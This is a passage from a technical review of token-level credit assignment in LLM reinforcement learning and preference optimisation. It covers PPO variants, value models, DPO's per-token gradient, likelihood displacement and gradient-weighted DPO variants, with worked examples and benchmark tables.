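VinePPO had the highest test accuracy for both models on both datasets, and its lead was larger on MATH than on the easier GSM8K. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared it with PPO and with four methods that give every token of a response the same weight: GRPO, RLOO, DPO-Positive (a version of DPO that adds a penalty if the correct response becomes less likely than under the reference policy) and RestEM, which repeatedly trains on the policy's own correct responses. PPO reached 42.8% on MATH with DeepSeekMath 7B. All the methods trained on 64 sampled responses per question, not counting VinePPO's extra continuations.

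VinePPO also had higher test accuracy than the other methods at the same training accuracy, so it seems to have generalised better. When the researchers raised the sampling temperature to 1.0, which makes the policy's responses more varied, PPO's training diverged, while VinePPO learned faster.

Kazemnejad and colleagues attribute the gap between PPO and VinePPO to the value estimates, because they changed nothing else. But their PPO runs used $\lambda = 1$, while VinePPO uses the change in value from one step to the next, as $\lambda = 0$ does. PPO's value errors therefore added noise without biasing the gradient, and VinePPO's advantage probably came from reducing that noise. The experiment shows that short-range differences are safe to use when the values are accurate, but it didn't test how much damage an inaccurate value model does at the lower settings of $\lambda$ that many developers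 use.

#### The cost of sampling

VinePPO needs no memory for a value model, but it generates much more text. The time per training step below is an average on MATH, and the last two columns show how much VinePPO saves in reaching PPO's best accuracy.

| Model | PPO, time per step | VinePPO, time per step | Reduction in steps | Reduction in total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | 80 s | 380 s | 9 times | 3.0 times |
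| DeepSeekMath 7B | 312 s | 583 s | 2.8 times | 1.51 times |

The figures for the 7B model are consistent. For the 1.1B model, taking one-ninth as many steps, each 4.75 times as long, would make training about 1.9 times faster, so the reported factor of 3.0 may be optimistic. In either case, spending more computation on each update reduced the total time. Kazemnejad and colleagues also compared 1, 3 and 9 continuations with RhoMath 1.1B. More continuations gave higher accuracy and faster overall training, even though each step took longer.

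Those responses had at most 1,024 tokens, and the computation needed rises steeply with length. Sampling $K$ continuations at each of the $n$ steps in a response of $L$ tokens takes about $KnL/2$ extra tokens, because on average half of the response remains to be written at each step. With nine continuations per step, a 400-token response in ten steps needs about 18,000 extra tokens. A 20,000-token response with steps of the same size is 50 times as long but needs about 45 million extra tokens, or 2,500 times as many. Longer steps would reduce the computation but make the credit coarser.

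Zhang also warns that the method itself can add noise to token-level credit, as Matteson (2026) found. Feeding a partial response back into a model as text doesn't restore the exact state the model was in when it wrote that text, including its stored intermediate calculations and the state of the random sampler. Zhang recommends running nominally identical branches several times to measure how much they differ. The noise probably matters little for a step worth −0.6, but it could exceed the tiny advantages of individual tokens.

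### Collapse on long reasoning chains

Because sampling takes so much compute for long responses, an accurate value model that needs little compute would be most useful there. PPO with a standard value model has done badly in this setting. Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition maths, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. They used two common defaults, $\lambda = 0.95$ and a value model that starts as a copy of a reward model. As soon as training began, responses became much shorter and accuracy fell. PPO's final accuracy on AIME problems was 5.6%.

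The automatic checker scored only the final answer and did not reward short responses, so the researchers looked for the cause in the advantages. They found that advantages were more inflated for earlier tokens. A value model copied from a reward model undervalues unfinished text, so its predictions rise along the response even where the chance of success stays the same. Each rise produces a positive temporal difference, and GAE adds these up over the rest of the response. The policy then learned to favour the kind of text that comes early in a response, and the long reasoning disappeared.

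The other cause they identify is the decay of the final reward. At $\lambda = 0.95$, a token 100 places from the end receives 0.6% of the reward directly, and at 1,000 places the share is about $5 \times 10^{-23}$. The advantage of an early token in a long response therefore comes almost entirely from value predictions.

The same decay slows the value model's training if its targets also use $\lambda = 0.95$, because information about the outcome then has to pass back through a chain of later predictions over many updates.

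#### Value pretraining and separate lambdas

Yuan and colleagues propose two remedies, combined as VC-PPO. One is value pretraining, in which a fixed policy generates responses and the value model trains on their actual outcomes, with $\lambda = 1$, until its predictions stabilise. Ordinary PPO training then starts from this value model.

During pretraining, the value model's loss fell quickly and then more slowly. The researchers interpret the fast phase as getting the predictions into the right range, and the slow phase as learning which tokens help. More pretraining wasn't always better. After 100 steps of policy training, the AIME score was 20.6% with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. Overfitting may explain the drop at 150 steps.

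The other remedy is to train the value model with $\lambda = 1$ and use a lower $\lambda$ for the policy's advantages. The researchers argue that a squared-error loss tolerates noisy targets better than a policy gradient does.

With both remedies, responses no longer collapsed. With contexts of up to 8,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 41.9% on AIME, compared with 5.6% for PPO and 35.8% for GRPO. At 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. Its advantage over GRPO was confined to competition maths, which made up most of the training data. GRPO was slightly ahead on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA (49.4% to 48.8%), and the two were almost level on Codeforces programming problems.

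The choice of $\lambda$ for the policy mattered a great deal. With the value model trained at 1, the AIME scores were as follows:

| Policy $\lambda$ | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME accuracy | 34.3% | 41.3% | 41.9% | 29.4% |

The run without separate lambdas also scored 29.4%, so it presumably used $\lambda = 1$ for both the policy and the value model. If so, it measures the benefit of a lower $\lambda$ for the policy but does not measure the harm of training the value model at 0.95.

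Kazemnejad and colleagues, in contrast, found that $\lambda = 1$ worked best. The difference is likely due in part to length, because the noise that a lower $\lambda$ removes increases with the number of tokens remaining, and the ByteDance responses could be many times longer. The value models also differed. Even at $\lambda = 0.99$, a token 1,000 places from the end gets almost none of the final reward directly. The good scores at 0.95 and 0.99 are therefore indirect evidence that the pretrained value model had learned something useful about partial responses.

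#### A lambda that depends on length

A fixed $\lambda$ treats a 200-token response and a 10,000-token response alike. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, instead set the policy's $\lambda$ separately for each response according to its length $l$:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}, \qquad \alpha = 0.05$$

This gives a $\lambda$ of 0.95 for a response of 400 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.998 for 10,000. GAE's weights on successive temporal differences add up to roughly $1/(1-\lambda)$, which equals $\alpha l$, so the effective window is always about 5% of the response.

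The formula gives the final reward almost no weight at the start of a response. The weight there is about $(1 - 1/(\alpha l))^l$, which for long responses approaches $e^{-20}$, or two billionths, whatever the length. Credit for early tokens therefore still depends on the value model, but it is based on the model's predictions over a longer stretch of text, which should average out some of the local errors.

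Yue and colleagues combined this formula with value pretraining, separate lambdas and four other changes to PPO, again with Qwen2.5 32B. Their method, VAPO, scored 60% on AIME 2024, compared with 5% for standard PPO and 50% for DAPO, an improved form of GRPO. They then removed one change at a time.

| Version | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full VAPO | 60% |
| Without value pretraining | 11% |
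| Without separate lambdas | 33% |
| Without length-adaptive $\lambda$ | 45% |
| Without a higher upper limit on clipping | 46% |
| Without equal weight for all tokens in the batch | 53% |
| Without an extra loss on correct responses | 54% |
| Without repeated sampling of each prompt | 55% |

The three largest drops came from removing the changes to the value model and GAE. The seven drops add up to 123 points, more than twice the total gain over PPO, so the changes must depend on one another. The lead over DAPO is weaker evidence for token-level credit, because VAPO also has features, such as the extra loss on correct responses, that could help without a value model.

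### A value model that never changes

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, take pretraining further by training a value model before policy training begins and then freezing it. They argue that in RLHF the value model learns only from the reward model's scores, and the reward model learned only from a fixed set of human preferences. Training a value model during the run therefore adds no new information about what people want, so the value model may as well learn directly from the preference data.

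This argument doesn't account for how values change as the policy learns. To allow for this, the researchers give the value model samples of the policy's other responses to show how it behaves. They also offer a proof that the two approaches lead to nearly the same gradient. But the proof assumes that both value estimates are already close to the current policy's true values, which becomes doubtful as the policy changes.

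On held-out preference data, the frozen model scored 68.1% with Llama 3 8B, compared with 60.6% for a value model trained during PPO. With Mistral 7B, the figures were 64.5% and 57.6%. Huang and colleagues turned the frozen model's token values into one score for the whole response, so the test doesn't measure how well either model ranks the steps within a response.

Chat models trained with a frozen value model did slightly to moderately better than those trained with PPO. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 39.2 with the frozen value model and 36.3 with PPO. When training started from the base model, the scores were 11.8 and 11.7. Freezing the value model also cut GPU memory use by 30–40% and training time by 30–45%. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a frozen model can't adapt as the policy changes. They tested chat rather than long mathematical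 reasoning, where the policy's chance of recovering from an error may change considerably during training.

### Predicting the changes in value

High benchmark scores show that a value model was useful in training, but not that it assigned credit to the right steps. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested credit assignment directly in *TPPO*. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on maths problems with PPO and examined five checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the policy wrote eight responses to each of 64 training prompts. The researchers estimated the value at nine points in every response, using 128 continuations per point, and checked whether the value model's predictions changed in the same direction as these estimates from each point to the next.

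The value model was right 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last. In one response, the policy correctly derived $\sin^2 x = 0$ and then claimed that $x = 0$ was the only solution. The estimated chance of success fell by 0.992, while the value model predicted a rise of 0.036.

Sampling noise explains part of the poor average. Where the true value hardly changes, the direction of the measured change is random, so no value model could predict it. This pulls every score towards 50%, but it can't explain a score below 50% or an error as large as the one in the example.

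#### Adding up evidence token by token

A standard value model predicts each value separately. Wang, Li and colleagues instead build on a relation between successive values that follows from Bayes' rule. With a reward of 1 or 0, $V/(1-V)$ gives the odds of success. Each new token multiplies these odds by the ratio of its probability in successful responses to its probability in failed ones. In logarithms, with $\text{logit}\,V = \log\frac{V}{1-V}$, the ratios add up:

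$$\text{logit}\,V(s_{t+1}) - \text{logit}\,V(s_t) = \log\frac{P(a_t \mid s_t, R=1)}{P(a_t \mid s_t, R=0)}$$

In the pens example, the chance of success after the multiplication is 0.7, so the odds are 7 to 3. Suppose, as before, that the policy gets the subtraction wrong one time in four and then has a 0.1 chance of success. The wrong subtraction appears in about 3.6% of the responses that succeed and 75% of those that fail, a ratio of 1 to 21. Multiplying 7/3 by 1/21 gives odds of 1 to 9, which correspond to a value of 0.1.

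The TPPO value model outputs one number per token, adds up the numbers so far and converts the total into a probability. It trains on the final outcome with a cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, and doesn't need extra samples or step labels. Each token's number affects all later predictions, so the errors in those predictions all help train it. The numbers aren't guaranteed to match the true ratios, because the training data only specify the outcome.

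#### How much this improves credit

To test the TPPO design separately from its effect on the policy, Wang, Li and colleagues trained several value models on responses from the same fixed policy. Standard value models predicted the direction of change correctly 50.5% of the time with a squared-error loss and 50.7% with cross-entropy. The TPPO model was correct 52.7% of the time, or 53.9% on changes larger than one standard error. The improvement is real but small, and even the TPPO model was not much better than guessing.

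The policy improved much more. Averaged over seven sets of maths problems, with eight responses per prompt in training, the scores were:

| Model | GRPO | PPO | VAPO | TPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.4% | 34.6% | 32.0% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 38.5% | 37.5% | 37.6% | 45.9% |

PPO did slightly worse than GRPO at both model sizes, as one would expect if its value model added little useful information about individual tokens. VAPO was no better than PPO here, although it had beaten DAPO by ten points in Yue and colleagues' experiments. Those experiments used a 32-billion-parameter model, much larger than the models here, so the two results don't necessarily conflict, but VAPO's large gain may not carry over to other set-ups.

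It is unclear how a few extra points of accuracy on the direction of change could produce such a gain. During training, the gap between the two value models widened to between 3.9 and 6.8 points at the last four checkpoints. The signs of the advantages also agreed with Monte Carlo estimates 15 to 20 points more often under TPPO. But these advantages used $\lambda = 1$, where the sign depends only on whether the response was correct, as long as the predicted value is between 0 and 1. TPPO's predictions always stay in this range, while a standard value model's can fall outside it, which may explain part of the better agreement.

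The loss function also matters. A standard value model trained with cross-entropy did better than ordinary PPO but worse than TPPO. When the researchers kept TPPO's running total but trained it with squared error, performance fell early and stayed well below the other versions. They attribute most of the gain to the running total, but in their experiments it worked only with cross-entropy.

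## How the DPO loss acts on every token of a response

PPO's token-level credit depends on how accurate its value model is. DPO has no value model and generates no text during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed that a classification loss on a fixed set of preference pairs can optimise the same KL-regularised objective as RLHF. The loss treats each response as a single unit, but its gradient reaches every token.

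### From the objective to a loss on pairs

For one prompt, the KL-regularised objective is a single average over responses sampled from the policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Now define a new distribution by multiplying the reference policy's probability for each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaling so that the total is 1:

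$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The scaling factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses to the prompt. With this definition, the objective equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The policy doesn't affect the first term, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. At $\beta = 0.1$, if one response's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's is about 2.7 times what it was under the reference policy.

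Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because there are far too many possible responses. But the same equation, solved for the reward, gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. DPO puts the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$ and makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The quantity $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ is the implicit reward. The margin $m$ is the implicit reward of the chosen response $y_w$ minus that of the rejected response $y_l$, and the loss for one pair is

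$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$$

### One coefficient for every token

The derivative of $-\log\sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference policy is frozen, so only the policy's two log-probabilities contribute to the gradient, and each is a sum over tokens. A step that reduces the loss therefore moves the weights in the direction

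$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^w_t \mid s^w_t) - \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^l_t \mid s^l_t)\right]$$

Every token has the coefficient $+\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ in the chosen response and $-\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ in the rejected response. If training starts from the reference policy, the margin $m is initially zero, so $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.5. At the common setting $\beta = 0.1$, the initial coefficients are therefore +0.05 and −0.05.

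As training separates the two responses, the coefficient shrinks for the whole pair at once, to about 0.012 at a margin of 2 and 0.002 at a margin of 4. If the rejected response has the higher implicit reward, with a margin of −2, the coefficient is 0.088, and it never exceeds $\beta$. This weighting concentrates training on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues (2023) found that a simpler version without it could make the model degenerate.

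A margin of 2 at $\beta = 0.1$ requires the log-ratios of the two responses to differ by 20. Over a few hundred tokens, an average change of less than 0.1 per token is enough. The loss is the same whether that change is spread evenly or concentrated on one decisive token, because it depends only on each response's total log-probability under the policy and under the reference policy. The reference code that Lambert reproduces computes the loss from these four totals per pair.

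The equation also does not divide by length. A rejected response of 400 tokens contributes twice as many gradient terms as one of 200 tokens, each with the same coefficient.

### The pens as a preference pair

Suppose the dataset pairs the failed pens response with a correct one that begins in exactly the same way:

- Chosen: "4 × 3 = 12. 20 − 12 = 8. 8 / 2 = 4."
- Rejected: "4 × 3 = 12. 20 − 12 = 6. 6 / 2 = 3."

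The two responses are identical up to "20 − 12 =". Each token in this shared text follows the same text in both responses, so its gradient is the same in both. The loss multiplies that gradient by +0.05 in one response and −0.05 in the other, so the two terms cancel exactly. They cancel throughout training because the two coefficients are always equal in size and opposite in sign. *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) derives this cancellation for the general case.

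The first tokens with any net effect are "8" and "6", so DPO starts assigning credit in the right place without a value model. But the penalty continues through "6 / 2 = 3", even though the division is correct. Some of those tokens, such as "/ 2 =", also occur in the chosen response, but they follow different text there, so their gradients needn't cancel.

Suppose the chosen response opens with "The pens cost 12 dollars in total" instead. The responses then differ from the first token, so no terms cancel exactly. Each token of the correct multiplication "4 × 3 = 12" now has a coefficient of −0.05, the same as the incorrect "6".

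| Part of the rejected response | Coefficient, same opening | Coefficient, different opening | True advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4 × 3 = 12" | 0 (cancels) | −0.05 | +0.1 |
| "20 − 12 =" | 0 (cancels) | −0.05 | 0 |
| "6" | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.6 |
| "6 / 2 = 3" | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.1 |

The DPO coefficients apply to each token, while the advantages apply to the part as a whole. For this table, we assume the policy always writes "20 − 12 =" after the multiplication, so the mistake accounts for the whole loss in value.

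Cancellation also has a drawback. Fodeh and colleagues point out that if the policy is unsure of a correct token in the shared opening, DPO does nothing directly to make that token more likely.

### Equal coefficients, unequal changes

DPO multiplies the log-probability gradient of every token in a response by the same coefficient. But how far a token's probability moves also depends on the size of its gradient, which depends on how probable the token already is.

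A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If a token has probability $p$, the derivative of $\log p$ is $1-p$ with respect to that token's logit, and minus the probability of the other token with respect to any other token's logit. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, note that the absolute values of these derivatives add up to $2(1-p)$.

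In the pens response, the policy might give "12" a probability of 0.99 after "4 × 3 =", and "6" a probability of 0.25 after "20 − 12 =". The gradient sizes are then 0.02 for "12" and 1.5 for "6", a 75-fold difference under the same coefficient. Predictable tokens therefore get smaller gradients, even where the two responses are worded differently.

However, the policy's uncertainty about a token is only a rough guide to the token's importance. A policy may give "So" and "Then" similar probabilities at the start of a sentence, and that choice gets a large gradient although it doesn't affect the answer. A mistaken token to which the policy gives 99% probability gets a very small gradient.

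Fodeh and colleagues studied models that extract information from text as structured records. Unimportant tokens are unusually easy to identify in this task because the records are full of brackets, quotation marks and field names. The tokens that determine whether a record is correct make up about 20% of the output on one dataset and 13% on the other. The researchers measured how the gradient was distributed and found that response-level versions of DPO could put a substantial part of it on formatting and other non-critical tokens. They call this gradient dilution.

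The softmax also creates an asymmetry between raising and lowering a probability. The gradient for a chosen token shrinks as its probability approaches 1, while the gradient for a rejected token grows towards its maximum of 2 as its probability approaches 0. The loss eventually stops lowering the rejected token's probability only because the coefficient $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ shrinks.

### When the chosen response becomes less likely

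The loss depends on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall while both responses lose probability. If the log-probability of the chosen response drops by 5 and that of the rejected response by 25, the margin at $\beta = 0.1$ rises from 0 to 2 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen responses' log-probability. Fodeh and colleagues show that the margin can also improve while an important token in the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as changes elsewhere make up for it.

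In one of the early accounts, Pal and colleagues (2024) suggested that displacement arises when the chosen and rejected responses differ in only a few tokens. The softmax gradient shows how this could happen. In the pens pair with the shared opening, suppose the policy gives the division sign a probability of 0.99 after the correct "8" and 0.9 after the mistaken "6". The upward push on the sign's logit is then proportional to 0.01 and the downward push to 0.1. If the model represents the two contexts similarly, the downward push outweighs the upward one, and the sign becomes less likely in the correct response too.

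The displacement penalty in DPO-Positive raises the coefficient on all the chosen tokens together, so it still assigns credit at the response level. It protects the chosen response as a whole but does not distinguish the sound steps in the rejected response from the faulty ones.

#### Displacement with a single token

Razin and colleagues tested whether displacement requires long responses or large datasets. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to agree or disagree using one token. They fine-tuned three models on the preferred tokens, then trained each with DPO on a single prompt, and repeated this for ten prompts. The table gives the average probability of the preferred token before training and at its lowest point during training, for some of the pairs they tried.

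| Model | Preferred token | Rejected token | Before | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 |

Some of the lost probability went to harmless variants, such as the same word with a space in front. But training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" also sharply raised the probability of "Yes".

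In a one-token response, all the credit goes to that token, so response-level credit can't have caused these failures. Better token-level credit might reduce displacement in long responses, but it wouldn't remove this cause of it.

The explanation that Razin and colleagues offer is geometric. The model condenses the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding $\mathbf{h}$, and each token $z$ has a vector $\mathbf{W}_z$ of its own. The inner product of the two is the token's logit. For a one-token pair, DPO moves $\mathbf{h}$ in the direction $\mathbf{W}_{\text{chosen}} - \mathbf{W}_{\text{rejected}}$, which changes the logit of every token $z$ in proportion to

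$$\left\langle \mathbf{W}_z,\; \mathbf{W}_{\text{chosen}} - \mathbf{W}_{\text{rejected}} \right\rangle$$

Take invented vectors with two coordinates, the first of which measures negation: (1, 1) for "No", (2, 0) for "Never" and (−2, 1) for "Yes". The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, 1). Moving $\mathbf{h}$ that way changes the logit of "Never" by −2 units, that of "No" by 0 and that of "Yes" by +3. "No" now beats "Never" by more, as intended, but the biggest winner is "Yes". What the two words share mostly cancels in the subtraction. (DPO also changes the token vectors themselves, which pushes "No" up and "Never" down, so the outcome depends on the balance.)

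#### Which pairs cause it

For longer responses, the same analysis leads to a measure of similarity, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $\mathbf{H}_w$ and $\mathbf{H}_l$ be the sums of the hidden embeddings over all positions in the chosen and rejected responses. The score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle \mathbf{H}_w, \mathbf{H}_l \rangle - \|\mathbf{H}_w\|^2$$

Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in the UltraFeedback dataset by this score and trained separate models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The chosen responses lost more probability at higher scores and gained probability at low ones. When they grouped pairs by edit distance instead, the chosen responses gained probability in almost every group. This is evidence against the number of differing tokens as a general explanation for the lost probability, although it may still matter for nearly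 identical pairs.

High-scoring pairs often had a rejected response longer than the chosen one. The researchers attribute this to the inner products of the embeddings, which are nearly always positive, so extra tokens in the rejected response raise the score. The pattern is also consistent with the DPO loss, in which each additional rejected token adds another downward push.

#### Refusals that turn into compliance

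The same paper shows that displacement can make a model refuse unsafe prompts less often after training meant to make it refuse more. The researchers sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT, and marked refusals as better than compliance. Both models already refused most of the time, so for over 70% of prompts both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma. Held-out prompts showed similar drops.

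Adding an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen responses prevented the fall. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores gave higher refusal rates than adding that loss did.

Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction following, so likelihood displacement may be harmless for that task. Lambert considers the practical effect of displacement poorly understood, but lists it as a possible reason online methods outperform DPO.

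### Where the lost probability goes

Ren and Sutherland describe a squeezing effect that follows from the softmax. A gradient step that penalises a rejected token lowers its logit and raises each other token's logit in proportion to that other token's current probability, so the most likely token gains the most. Suppose four possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and training penalises the last one. A gradient step of size 1 on the logits changes the probabilities to about 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The second token loses about 0.06, even though the rejected token started at only 0.01. If the second token belongs to the chosen response, penalising the rejected token has therefore made a chosen token less likely.

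The effect is strongest when the rejected text was already improbable, as it often is when the responses come from another model. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows this on Pythia-410M, a small open model trained on a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Both the preferred and rejected responses became less likely, while the model's most confident outputs became more likely. Text that was already unlikely was suppressed most.

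*DPO-Shift* (2025) also finds this decline in test data, for both chosen and rejected responses. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), an additional fine-tuning loss keeps the likelihood of the chosen responses roughly steady. With this loss and a length-normalised version of DPO, the implicit reward of the chosen responses stayed between −0.07 and +0.05 while that of the rejected responses fell to −14.2, so almost all of the margin came from making rejected responses less likely.

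Another argument holds that the decline is inevitable. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises it as follows: the expected log-ratio between the trained policy and the reference policy is tied to a KL divergence, which is never negative. If chosen responses are typical samples from the reference policy, the average log-ratio over them is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\right) \le 0$$

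Rafailov and colleagues also connect falling implicit rewards to the choice of reference policy. When training starts from the reference policy, any change to the policy lowers the average implicit reward over all the responses that the reference policy could produce. But a dataset contains only some of those responses, and training can make them more likely, as it did for the pairs with low CHES scores.

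### Measuring which rejected tokens do harm

If lowering one rejected token also lowers the chosen response, the gradients should reveal it. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of a rejected token's log-probability and $g^+$ that of the chosen response's. A small step of size $\eta$ against the rejected token changes the chosen response's log-probability by approximately

$$-\eta\,\langle g_t, g^+ \rangle$$

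Penalising the token harms the chosen response if the inner product is positive and helps it if the inner product is negative. In GAW-PO (gradient-aligned token weights), Dutulescu and colleagues compute this alignment for every token in the rejected response and reduce the penalty on tokens where it is high.

They make some adjustments to the basic formula. A near-certain token has almost no gradient, so they scale up each chosen token's gradient by $1/(2(1-p))$ to stop a few surprising tokens from dominating $g^+$. They also compare each rejected token with the average chosen gradient over the whole dataset and keep the larger of the two alignments, $s_t$. The weight on the rejected token is then

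$$w_t = \sigma\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'} |s_{t'}|}\right)$$

The fraction lies between −1 and 1, so the weights lie between 0.27 and 0.73. The token that is most harmful to penalise still keeps about a quarter of its DPO penalty, and the one that is most useful to penalise loses about a quarter. The average weight in their data was 0.489, just below the 0.5 that a token with zero alignment gets. Alignment was therefore slightly positive on average, though taking the larger of two alignments favours positive values. They don't report the share of rejected tokens with positive alignment.

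In their examples, the weights often depend on context. When a prompt asked for data and no other text, the marker that opens a code block got a high weight because it broke the instruction. The same marker got a low weight when another prompt had no such instruction. In a chemistry answer, the token "acid" got a low weight where it was correct and a high weight where it was wrong.

The weights also stop shared openings from cancelling exactly. A shared token has a weight of 1 in the chosen response but at most 0.73 in the rejected one, so the net effect is to raise its probability. In the pens pair, this would reinforce "4 × 3 = 12", but it would also reinforce any mistake that both responses shared.

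#### Results with and without equal settings

Dutulescu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on about 209,000 preference pairs and averaged its scores over 11 benchmarks of maths, reasoning, programming and general knowledge. At $\beta = 0.1$, GAW-PO scored 41.99, DPO 41.02 and the starting model 39.86. But GAW-PO's learning rate was five times DPO's in this comparison. The two methods performed similarly at large values of $\beta$ when both used the higher rate, so the lead of about one point may have little to do with credit assignment.

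Lower values of $\beta$ produced a clearer difference between DPO and GAW-PO. A small $\beta$ lets the policy move much further before the coefficient shrinks. At $\beta = 0.002$, the log-ratios must differ by 1,000 to give a margin of 2. With equal learning rates, DPO did best at around $\beta = 0.02$ and lost almost all its ability at 0.002. GAW-PO remained stable at 0.002 and reached its best average, 47.82, which was higher than DPO's best in the sweep.

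GAW-PO roughly halves the total penalty on rejected responses, and this alone could explain its stability. The researchers therefore trained two control versions at $\beta = 0.002$, one with a weight of 0.489 on every rejected token and one with random weights between 0 and 1.

| Benchmark | GAW-PO | Same weight on every token | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 | 47.8 | 45.7 | 44.5 |
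| HumanEval+ (programming) | 75.4 | 62.4 | 53.9 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 67.8 | 65.0 | 64.0 |
| MATH | 76.6 | 76.7 | 76.6 |

A uniform reduction was enough to prevent the collapse, and choosing the weights by gradient added 2.1 points. More than half of that gain came from one benchmark, HumanEval+. On MATH, it made no difference which tokens received the higher weights.

Computing the weights took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with about 40 for a training run, but one set of weights can be reused across many runs. To make the calculation feasible, the researchers measured gradients in a small add-on to the network, which had about 160 million parameters, and did not recompute the weights as the policy changed. They tested only one model and one dataset, so it is unclear how far the result generalises.

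### Whether the errors average out

A sound step appears in chosen responses as well as rejected ones, so over many pairs the wrong penalties may cancel. This holds under favourable conditions. Suppose each pair consists of one correct and one incorrect response, both sampled from the policy, and half of all responses begin with "4 × 3 = 12". The chance of success is 0.6 at the start and 0.7 after that step. The step then appears in about 58% of correct responses and 38% of incorrect ones, so it receives +0.05 more often than −0.05 and the net push is upward.

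More generally, let $V_0$ be the chance of success at the start, $V'$ the chance after a step, and $q$ the share of responses that contain the step together with the same preceding text. At the start of training, the step's average coefficient per pair is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\left(\frac{qV'}{V_0} - \frac{q(1-V')}{1-V_0}\right) = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{q\,(V' - V_0)}{V_0(1-V_0)}$$

This is proportional to $V' - V_0$, the expected credit that an online method would assign with the starting value as its baseline. DPO's first update therefore points in the same direction as the policy gradient on average, despite errors in individual pairs. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) finds a related result for whole responses. Throughout training, a response becomes more likely when its true chance of winning a comparison exceeds the chance implied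 by the current model.

The averaging fails if the chosen and rejected responses come from different sources. Rafailov et al. (2023) describe sampling both responses from the reference policy, but acknowledge that people would rather reuse public datasets. If a stronger model wrote all the chosen responses in its own style, the phrase "4 × 3 = 12" might appear only in the rejected ones. More pairs of the same kind would repeat the error instead of cancelling it.

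Averaging also works less well when there are few pairs per prompt, because a particular step may then occur only once and can be averaged only with similar steps in other problems, through the weights they share. The coefficients are equal only at the start of training. Later, a sound step may receive +0.012 in a pair that the model already ranks correctly and −0.05 in one that it doesn't, so the two contributions no longer balance.

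In the GAW-PO controls, the placement of the weights had no effect in mathematics. Averaging could explain this, because similar calculations recur in both chosen and rejected responses, but the result could be explained equally well by weights that failed to identify the important tokens. In programming, placement mattered a great deal, so any averaging there was not enough.

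## The token-level rewards implicit in a DPO model

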